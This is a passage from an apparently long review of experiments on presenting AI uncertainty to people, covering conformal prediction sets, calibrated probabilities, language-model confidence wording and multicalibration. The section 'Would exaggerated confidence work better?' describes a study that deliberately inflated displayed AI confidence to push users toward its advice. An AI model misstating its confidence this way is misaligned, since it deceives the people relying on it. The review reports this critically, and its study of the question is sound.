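Across all photographs, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the model's first choice, 64% with ten choices and 66% with conformal sets. Help from the model raised accuracy by at least 22 percentage points, while accuracy differed by at most 3 points between the three ways of presenting that help.

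The averages combine very different results for different kinds of photographs. On ordinary photographs that were easy for the model, people tended to do better with the first choice or ten choices than with a set. On hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, which averaged 8 labels, people were right 74.2% of the time with sets, 64.5% with ten choices and 55.6% with the first choice, but the margins of error overlap. On hard ordinary photographs with longer sets, which averaged more than 50 labels, people with sets were right only 52.8% of the time.

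People did not always pick the correct label when it was on the screen. When they mislabeled ordinary photographs, the correct label was on the screen 60% of the time for people shown prediction sets and 80% of the time for people shown ten choices.

On corrupted photographs that were still easy for the model, people answered correctly 79.5% of the time with sets, 85.7% with ten choices and 89.6% with the first choice. Sets did better than the other two displays only on corrupted photographs that were hard for the model. For these, the table shows how often each display contained the correct label and how often people chose it.

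| Display | Shorter sets (30 labels): truth on display | Shorter sets: people correct | Longer sets (91 labels): truth on display | Longer sets: people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| First choice | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten choices | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets did well here because they grew until they included the correct answer again, while the other displays kept their fixed length and usually missed it. But on the photographs with longer sets, people shown the sets were only as accurate as they would have been without any AI. On the same photographs, the ten-choice display lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points compared with no AI. Since Zhang and colleagues assigned the displays at random, this drop is good evidence of counterfactual harm, where people who would have been right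 alone end up wrong because of the AI.

Each category had only ten photographs, so a few unusual ones could change the figures considerably. People without help were more than twice as accurate on the photographs with longer sets as on those with shorter sets, even though the photographs with longer sets were harder for the model. This difference is hard to explain except by the choice of photographs.

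The good coverage on corrupted photographs was also partly luck. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study, wrote on a statistics blog that the sets had more than 80% coverage over the full collection, compared with 43% for the first choice. Lowering the sets' coverage that much would have required a lot of deliberate selection. She thinks the results are most relevant when conformal sets are expected to hold up better than the alternatives as conditions change, but doubts that anyone would know this in advance.

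### How both trials can be right

Cresswell and colleagues found a clear advantage for conformal sets on ordinary cases, and Zhang and colleagues did not. One reason is that the sets in the second study were longer. Cresswell and colleagues used tasks with 10 or 20 possible answers, and their sets contained about two on average. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 possible labels, and their sets often contained dozens. They also picked photographs to give equal weight to shorter and longer sets. In the ordinary collection they drew from, 56% of photographs had a set with at most one label, so someone labeling random photographs from it would see far fewer long sets than the participants did.

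The two trials also compared conformal sets with different alternatives. The first used a plain list of three answers, which has no information about uncertainty, so a conformal set adds some. The alternatives in the second already included probabilities, which can distinguish cases that have the same set. On ordinary photographs, these probabilities were well calibrated, and the sets added little. On hard corrupted photographs, the probabilities became unreliable, and the sets regained an advantage because they got longer.

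An earlier and much smaller experiment fits this account. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) showed 18 small photographs to two groups of 15 people. One group saw the model's first choice for each photograph, and the other saw a conformal set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, though with so few people the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The researchers had picked the photographs by hand so that for a third of them the first choice was wrong but the set contained the right answer, which should have favored the sets.

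In a second experiment with 60 people, Babbar and colleagues compared ordinary conformal sets with a system that left some photographs to the person and gave shorter sets for the others. Accuracy was 67% with the ordinary sets and 76% with the system. But the photographs left to the person were ones where the ordinary set did not contain the correct label, so the choice of photographs again influenced the result. On the remaining photographs, where both kinds of set contained the correct label, accuracy was 88% with the shorter sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference just short of statistical significance.

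In the first experiment, people rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10 with sets and 5.9 with the first choice, although they did equally well with both. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much of their earnings they would pay to keep their display for another round. The average offers ranged from \$1.70 to \$1.84, but the displays had raised earnings by \$0.86 to \$0.98. Ratings of trust or usefulness therefore don't reliably show whether people decide better.

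### Equal coverage can widen the gap between groups

Many researchers regard equal coverage across groups as a standard of fairness, and using a separate threshold for each group provides it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether equal coverage leads to equal benefits.

They ran another preregistered trial with 600 people and three tasks, which were to identify occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, and emotions from voice recordings. The people in the photographs, biographies and recordings were grouped by age or gender. Some participants had no help, and others saw sets with either a single threshold for everyone or a separate threshold for each group. A fourth condition used a method that fixes the average length of the sets rather than their coverage.

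The researchers measured the benefit for each group with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer with the sets by the odds without help. If people were right 60% of the time without help, an odds ratio of 1.4 would mean they were right about 68% of the time with the sets. The researchers divided the odds ratio of the group that benefited most by that of the group that benefited least, so a result of 1 means equal benefit. Each table cell gives the figure for a single threshold, then for separate thresholds.

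| Task | Largest gap in coverage (points) | Largest gap in average set length | Largest ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Recordings, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Separate thresholds for each group made coverage more equal but benefits less equal in every task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model is less accurate for one group, so raising that group's coverage requires adding answers to its sets, while the other group's sets can become shorter. If people do better with shorter sets, the group that the model already served well gains the most.

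With separate thresholds, the odds of a correct answer were 37% higher than with no help for photographs of younger people and 9% lower for photographs of older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant. The largest ratio between groups can never be below 1, so it tends to exceed 1 by chance, especially with four age groups. The main evidence that separate thresholds widen the gap is that this ratio rose in all three tasks, which would happen about one time in eight even if the choice of threshold had no effect on it.

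Cresswell and colleagues instead recommend making sets equally long across groups, or making single-answer sets equally common. None of their conditions was designed to do either, and one result is evidence against equal lengths. For the biographies, the method that fixed the average length gave men and women sets of almost exactly the same length, but its ratio of benefits was 1.34, slightly higher than with separate thresholds. Equal lengths would also hide that the model is less reliable for one group, and that group's sets would omit the correct answer more often.

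The trial shows that coverage for a group is a property of the prediction sets and can't replace measuring outcomes for the people in that group. A clinic that equalizes coverage between younger and older patients would still need to check how accurately its doctors diagnose each group.

### Probabilities beside a single answer

Most AI systems in everyday use give one answer, so the simplest way to show uncertainty is to add a probability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with giving the answer alone and with adding an explanation. Participants either found the missing panel in visual patterns or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had 20 people, who each answered ten questions.

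People solved 24.6% of the visual puzzles without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help, depending on the kind of help. The group that saw the model's probability for every possible answer scored highest, but not significantly higher than the group that saw only the model's answer. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer.

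The researchers picked questions so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. If a model is usually right more often than that, even well-calibrated probabilities will be too high on those questions. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much showing probabilities can help people in normal use. With 20 people per group, it could also have missed a moderate benefit.

The AI's probabilities for the visual puzzles seem to have contained information that people did not use. Cohen and colleagues took the same responses and applied a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its probability was well above the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule was right 69.5% of the time, 9 percentage points more often than the people were. Since the researchers devised this comparison after the experiment, it needs to be tested on new participants.

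An explanation written by a language model had a much larger effect on the logic questions. It raised accuracy to 72.5%, while the AI alone scored 60%. People could use the reasoning to check the answer, and they corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. On the visual puzzles, explanations had no such benefit. People who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest share in any condition, though the differences between conditions were not quite significant.

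In an initial experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people an AI's help with visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without changing people's confidence. Seeing an explanation afterwards raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

### Uncertainty in the answers of language models

Language models usually answer in sentences, and readers have to infer from these how far to trust the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. After reading a model's explanation, 301 participants estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

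Steyvers and colleagues use two measures to compare the model's confidence with people's confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the actual share of correct answers. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates correct answers from wrong ones.

People overestimated how often the models' answers were correct when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models then wrote explanations that began with words of low, medium or high confidence. When these words matched the model's internal confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

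This is encouraging, because the information was already in the model and only had to be shown to the reader. But the researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the three models they used, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected the models to be as accurate as they are on ordinary questions would have overestimated them even without being misled by the explanations. Most participants also lacked the expertise to check the answers. The two gaps concern people's beliefs about the model, and narrowing them doesn't guarantee better decisions.

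A model and its reader also need to mean the same thing by words of confidence. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took from earlier psychological studies the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions of uncertainty, such as 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". They then asked language models to use such expressions in their answers and tested how well the human numbers predicted whether an answer was correct. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where answers that sounded more confident were less likely to be right.

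Models often use "possible" when they are much more certain than a person using the word would be. Duan and colleagues therefore use a model's record of correct and wrong answers to learn a separate number for each expression. A computer can use these numbers directly, but a human reader would still give "possible" its ordinary meaning unless the system translated it first.

### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

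A long answer may contain both well-established claims and guesses, so a single uncertainty figure can be too coarse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested finer-grained displays of uncertainty on 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person judged eight difficult medical questions after reading a language model's answer to each one. Four of the answers were correct and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the internet.

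All participants read the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A third group saw a diagram of the argument with an uncertainty score for each step. The fourth group saw each word colored by the probability the model had given it.

| Display | Correct decisions | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
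| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate, but they changed behavior. People who saw colored words agreed with the AI more often. People who saw a figure for each step were less confident in their own answers, yet they checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without an uncertainty display, and searched the internet for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside sources. It may also have given them a false sense of having checked the answer, since their accuracy did not improve.

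The quality of the uncertainty figures may explain this result. The model estimated its own uncertainty for the whole answer and for each step, and such estimates tend to be overconfident. The word colors were calculated differently, so any difference between the displays could be due to the method of calculation as well as the format. The researchers also balanced the questions by both correctness and degree of uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, the figures could not have helped any user tell them apart.

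In every condition, people were still more accurate than the AI, which was right half the time. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI, so the participants might have done just as well with a search engine alone.

### What happens with professionals?

Nearly all participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals have more knowledge of their own and more practice making the decision, but not necessarily more practice with statistics.

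In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) studied 16 people at a German hospital. Twelve planned shifts as ward managers or their assistants, and the other four were nurses. Participants used three versions of a prototype that predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed only the forecast line, another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, and a third also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

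The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, based on both the share of the days a participant named that were correct and the share of all correct days that the participant named. Participants scored about 0.95 when asked which days needed a change in staffing, with or without the band. They scored 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the forecast of absences was most uncertain. Participants could read a short explanation on the screen that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

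The comparison with past forecasts helped people find more of the days when absence forecasts were most uncertain. On the question about care demand, the score fell to 0.28, though this drop could be due to chance because there were so few participants.

Showing the band lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, or to 4.4 when past forecasts were shown too. Lower confidence can be reasonable, since the forecast was uncertain. But people who cannot tell which days are uncertain can only become less confident about all of them, which does not help them decide where to add a nurse.

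The study was small, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit their questions. The staffing task was also easy to solve from the forecast line alone, so the band could not improve decisions. The results are evidence about whether professionals can read prediction intervals, but they leave open whether trained users would plan better shifts with them. The format of the uncertainty may also matter. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment in which people adjusted their reliance on the AI more appropriately when it expressed its uncertainty as a frequency, such as cases out of a hundred.

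### Better than the person, but not better than both

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a measure nearly the same as Cohen's d). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

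People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (effect size −0.54). On average, neither showing the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would give, because experiments with and without such displays also differed in their tasks, models and participants.

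The trial by Cresswell and colleagues with three-answer lists and conformal sets follows the same pattern, although it came too late to be included in the meta-analysis. People and the model together did better than either alone only in the object task, where people were better than the model. In the emotion and name tasks, the model was better, and people with conformal sets did worse than the model alone. The logic questions with explanations are an exception to the general result for decisions with AI help, since people scored 12.5 points higher than an AI that was right 60% of the time.

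AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so they now outperform the people they work with more often. The meta-analysis suggests that adding a person tends to reduce accuracy in such cases. But this need not happen if the person has information the model lacks. In all the trials of conformal sets, the person and the model saw the same photograph, text or recording, so the person could help only by interpreting it better. A doctor can also get new information from the patient, for example by asking whether a rash appeared after a walk in the woods.

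## What if the person knows something the model does not?

Suppose a model gives a group of emergency patients a 30% risk of a serious infection, and treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 50%. The 30% figure is calibrated, since 30 of every 100 such patients have the infection. But 20 of the 100 have a sign, such as a stiff neck, that the doctor can see and the model cannot. Their risk is 90%, so treating them is worthwhile, while the risk of the other 80 is 15%. The 30% figure is correct for the group as a whole, because 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

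A doctor who follows the model treats nobody and misses all 30 infections. If she treated the 20 patients with the sign, she would catch 18 infections, miss 12 and treat two people needlessly, for a total of 14 errors instead of 30.

Prediction sets have the same problem. A set that contains only "no infection" is right for 70% of this group but for only 10% of the patients with the sign.

Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who argue for calibrated probabilities usually assume, but rarely state, that the user has no information the model lacks. If a doctor does have such information, the model's probability is correct on average for patients who look alike to the model, but she is deciding about patients she can tell apart.

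### Combining two opinions

The doctor could combine the model's figure with what she sees. In this group, the sign is 21 times as common among infected patients (18 of 30) as among uninfected patients (2 of 70). Multiplying the model's odds of 3 to 7 by 21 gives the correct odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. This works because the model's figure does not already account for the sign.

Now suppose her evidence is a blood test the model has already used. The risk before the test was 10%, and a positive result is four times as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones, so the model reports 31%. If she counts the test again, she gets 64% and treats a patient she should not.

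*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this error, which economists call correlation neglect. In its model, the benefit of AI help is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using the help badly. The penalty depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

When the person's information overlaps little with the AI's, she does better with the AI than without it, even if she double-counts what they share. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a good enough AI improves them. With high overlap, whichever of the two is better should decide alone. If the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap. These results come from a mathematical model, and it would be difficult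 to measure how much a real doctor's information overlaps with a real AI's. A doctor and an AI could reduce double-counting by exchanging estimates over several rounds.

### Why calibration can defeat a sensible user

Even a doctor who weighs both her own opinion and the model's can make poor decisions. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider yes-or-no decisions in which a person first forms her own confidence that the answer is yes and then sees the model's. They call a way of deciding monotone if more confidence from either the person or the model never changes a yes into a no, and they regard this as a requirement of rationality. For example, a doctor who would treat when she and the model are both 70% confident should also treat when both are 80% confident.

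There are provably infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk, yet every monotone decision rule is worse than the best possible rule. This can happen even if the model outputs the exact probability given all its inputs.

The smallest example in their proof has six equally common combinations of human and model confidence. The table shows this example with true risks of 20% and 80%.

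| Doctor's own confidence | Model shows 40% | Model shows 50% | Model shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The model is calibrated, since the average risk in each column equals the figure at the top. The doctor's confidence is informative too, with average risks of 20%, 50% and 60% in the three rows. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat patients in the three combinations with an 80% risk, which is right 80% of the time. But when the model shows 50%, this means treating if the doctor's confidence is medium and not treating if it is high. A monotone doctor can't do this. She does best by treating in both cases, which makes her right 70% of the time.

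"Rational" has a narrow meaning here, since an ideal user who knew the whole table would break the monotone pattern. In practice, doctors don't have such a table, and few people would learn from experience to trust a prediction less when they are more confident themselves. The theorem shows only that such situations exist, so how often they arise is an empirical question.

### Human-alignment and multicalibration

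Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a property that rules out such tables. Write h for the person's confidence, b for the model's, and Y = 1 for a yes. The model's confidence is perfectly human-aligned if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

When the person and the model are both at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, a yes must be at least as common in the first group. An approximate version, α-alignment, allows violations of up to α and lets the developer leave out a share α/2 of the cases at each level of human confidence. Human-aligned calibration means that the model's confidence is both α-aligned and calibrated to within α.

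With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is optimal. With α-alignment, some monotone policy comes close, and the most it can lose is

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))],

where u(t, y) is the utility of decision t when the answer is y. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the loss is at most 2.5α, so an alignment error of 0.04 costs at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. The guarantee is that a good monotone policy exists. The person still has to find it.

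One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many groups at once, including overlapping groups. Computer scientists introduced it to make predictions fair to different groups of people. Here, each group contains the cases in which the person reported the same confidence. If the model is calibrated to within α/2 in each group, it has α-aligned calibration. A displayed 60% then means a risk of about 60% whatever the person's confidence was, so a higher displayed figure means a higher risk.

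Since these groups do not overlap, the procedure is simple:

1. Collect past cases with the person's confidence, the model's confidence and the true answer.
2. Separate the cases by the person's confidence.
3. Within each level, sort the cases by the model's confidence and divide them into bins of equal size.
4. For a new case, show the share of yes answers in the matching bin.

In the table above, the doctor would first report "medium" or "high", and the screen would then show 80% or 20% instead of 50%. In the infection example, if she reported high confidence only for patients with the sign, the screen would show 90% for them and 15% for the rest.

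The number of cases needed grows with the number of confidence levels and with 1/α², so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. The person must also state her opinion before seeing the model's figure, and the model must use that opinion to calculate the figure. If the displayed figure is accurate for her level of confidence, her best decision is to follow it, because it already includes her opinion. The figure still omits anything she knows that her reported confidence does not convey.

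Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in 15,063 predictions from an existing dataset, made by 471 Americans on four tasks. The tasks were to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph and sarcasm in online comments, and to predict whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. People with the model's help did better than the model alone only in the city task, which also had the best alignment.

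The other results fit the pattern less clearly. The researchers measured how well each source separated yes from no cases, on a scale where 50% is chance. In the income task, which had the worst alignment, people with help scored 79.9% and the model 80.0%. In the painting task, alignment was much better, but people scored 82.0% and the model 86.7%. There were only four tasks and they differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urged caution about their conclusions.

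### A card game with misleading cards

They then ran a randomized experiment, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile would be red or black. They stated their confidence, saw an AI's probability of red, and could then change their guess. Participants earned 12 pence for each correct guess and lost 12 pence for each wrong one.

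The AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it displayed, half of the piles had a higher share of red cards and half had a lower share. The 21 visible cards were the participants' private information, and the researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. One group of 99 people saw an unbiased sample. For another group of 102, the selection favored red cards when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's figure suggested, and black cards when it had more. Among piles with the same AI figure, these participants were therefore more confident of red when the pile had fewer reds. For a third group of 100, the selection exaggerated how far the pile differed from the AI's figure.

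The largest alignment error was 0.20 in the group with misleading cards, 0.06 with unbiased cards and 0.10 with exaggerated cards. The main outcome was how often people's final guess matched the pile's majority color. Among people whose first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the right color more often than those in the misleading-card group, by at least 15 percentage points.

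This is a large difference, but the groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in their alignment. Comparing only rounds with the same kind of first guess removes part of this problem. The groups are still not fully comparable, because a person with misleading cards may have had stronger reasons to keep her wrong guess.

A fourth group of 100 people gives a cleaner test. They saw the same misleading kind of cards, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's figures using data from 302 other participants. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. The share of best guesses rose by only 2 percentage points, whether people's first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with more data and finer bins. So far, the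 experiment supports multicalibration much less than it supports the general link between alignment and good decisions.

The best accuracy a monotone player could reach was nearly the same in all groups, so the limit from the earlier theorem cannot explain the 15-point difference. Alignment may instead make it easier to work out when to trust the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Without alignment, a person has to learn separately what to do for each combination of her own confidence and the AI's. If she has four levels of confidence and the AI has 100 possible figures, there are 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs only four cutoffs, one for each level of her own confidence, and says yes when the AI's figure is above the cutoff.

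Without alignment, the total loss over T decisions from not yet knowing the best policy must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to √(400 × T). With alignment, a simple algorithm keeps this loss to the order of √(4 × T × log T), however many figures the AI can display. This assumes that the learner finds out the true answer after every decision, including what would have happened under a different decision. The result is about an algorithm, and people may learn differently.

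### Would exaggerated confidence work better?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately made the AI's confidence less accurate. They had noticed that people changed their answers only about half the time after seeing advice, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. If people give advice too little weight, showing more confidence might correct for this.

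The researchers first collected several thousand responses on the same four tasks, which involved paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Participants gave an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could adjust their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. The researchers used these responses to train one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their answer after seeing the advice, and another to predict by how much. Using these networks' predictions, they then searched for the change in displayed confidence that should make the final answers most accurate.

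The change rescaled the log-odds of the advice and added a constant that pushed all advice away from 50%, but it never reversed the recommended answer. For example, a constant of 1 with no rescaling would raise 60% confidence to 80%, and no advice would appear with less than 73% confidence.

In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, half saw the original advice and half saw the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. The same adjustment raised British participants' accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

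These tasks favored exaggeration. In the original data, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people who received advice were right 75.5% of the time, so pushing them toward the advice was almost certain to raise their average accuracy. The researchers had also told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, so on paintings some of the exaggeration may have corrected an understatement. The gains were smaller where the advice was less accurate.

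The same adjustment could do harm when a doctor has private information. A constant of 1 would turn the 30% risk in the infection example into 14%, including for the patients with the stiff neck. The method learns how people use advice on average, so it can also mislead people who already rely on the advice enough.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and write that it is not suitable for practical use. Their participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not notice the exaggeration. A doctor who uses a system for months could discover that predictions it gives with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, and start to discount its confidence. The developers would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Patients and hospitals might also want the true figure for other decisions, such as whether a treatment is worth its side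 effects.

Multicalibration also adjusts the displayed figure to the person, but the adjusted figure is still a true frequency for cases like hers. Learning more about the system would therefore only give her more reason to trust it. However, multicalibration improved decisions much less in the card game than exaggeration did in the painting experiment, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

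### How can we tell whether the person knows more?

Comparing the accuracy of doctors and models can't show whether doctors have information the model lacks. A doctor might notice an important sign but use the rest of the patient's data so badly that a simple formula beats her. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that separates the question of whether doctors have such information from the question of whether they are more accurate than the model.

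The test looks for pairs of patients whose records are identical and swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors know nothing beyond the record, swapping should make no difference on average. If swapping usually makes the decisions worse, the doctors must have told the patients apart using something not in the record. Repeating the random swaps many times shows how likely the doctors would be to do as well as they did by luck.

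Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can ask about these. Admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or would have had to return if sent home. Sending a patient home counted as correct if none of this happened.

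| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of high-risk patients admitted | Share of low-risk patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple cutoff of 1 identified almost as many high-risk patients as the doctors did and avoided more needless admissions. Yet the doctors passed the test for private information. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, the doctors had admitted only one patient and only one turned out to need admission. They had admitted the right one in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

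This is convincing evidence that the doctors knew something, but they may not have known much, since their knowledge made a visible difference in only 44 of 1,000 pairs. Their knowledge was also private only in the sense that it was missing from the nine facts, and the full medical record might have given a model the information about blood thinners too. And if admission itself makes urgent treatment more likely, decisions could match outcomes even if the doctors had no foresight. Alur and colleagues consider this a minor problem here because a different specialist decided on the treatment, and because they could see whether patients who had been sent home came back.

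The test needs near-identical cases, which hardly exist for photographs or X-rays. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore groups cases that a chosen class of models can't tell apart. Within such a group, no model's predictions are more than weakly related to the true answer. If a person's judgments are clearly related to it, they contain information that those models miss. Finding the groups is another use of multicalibration. The paper proves that, within the group, a simple formula based on the person's judgment then has a lower squared error than any of the models, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and answer, up to a small approximation error.

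One study tested eight leading models and three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists and models did about equally well on average. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight models reported a collapse. Among the patients in this group without one, the three radiologists correctly ruled it out for 43%, 48% and 19% respectively, but they also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the real collapses.

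The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no extra facts about the patients and must have read the images differently from the models. The majority opinion of five other radiologists counted as the true answer, which may favor the human readers if radiologists share habits that the models lack. The result also depends on the models tested, and a better model might have recognized the healthy patients.

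### Does the knowledge change the decision?

A test can show that a person has private information without showing that the information would improve decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure its value as how much better an ideal user would do with both the person's judgment and the AI's prediction than with the prediction alone. To estimate this gain, they train one predictor on past AI predictions and another on AI predictions together with human judgments, choose the best action according to each, and compare the payoffs. In the infection example, adding the doctor's judgment would raise correct decisions from 70% to 86%, a gain of 16 percentage points.

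The same method can measure what the AI adds to a person's judgment. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with an AI that had more to add by this measure. An earlier paper on the approach, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), notes that this, too, is the most an ideal user could gain.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, criticize the tests by Alur and colleagues for measuring the wrong thing. Knowledge has value in a decision only if it changes what one does. If treatment were worthwhile only above a risk of 95%, the stiff neck would raise the risk from 30% to 90% and the patient would still go untreated. If treatment were worthwhile above 10%, everyone would get it with or without a stiff neck. In both cases, the doctor knows much more than the model, but her knowledge has no value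 for this decision.

For each case, they calculate the expected loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing the person's opinion. They prove that the average of this loss equals the value of consulting the person. In the infection example, the loss is 0.8 for the fifth of patients with the sign, because treating them is right 90% of the time and not treating them is right 10% of the time. The loss is zero for the other patients, so the average is 0.16, the same as the 16 points above.

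Shah and colleagues applied this to five radiologists and five conditions on chest X-rays. For each of the 25 pairs of radiologist and condition, they measured how closely the radiologist's opinion's improvement to the prediction matched that opinion's value for the decision.

| Risk above which it pays to act | Average correlation between better prediction and better decisions | Combinations in which the opinion had any decision value |
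|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 |

The radiologists, images and model were the same in every row, and only the weights given to errors differed. With a cutoff of 5/6, the radiologist's opinion would have left the decision unchanged in an average of 97% of cases, even among those where radiologist and model disagreed most. These values are estimates because they rely on a statistical model of how an opinion should change the risk.

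The criticism is fair if someone uses a test for private information to decide where doctors should spend their time. But knowledge that is useless today may become useful when the costs or available treatments change, or when it is combined with other evidence. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is enough alone to justify treatment. If 1% of patients have the disease and each source finds a sign that is 20 times as common in sick patients, either sign alone gives a risk of 17%. If the signs are independent, both together give 80%. At a treatment cutoff of 50%, neither source is useful alone, but together they can identify patients who should be treated.

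### How often do people know more?

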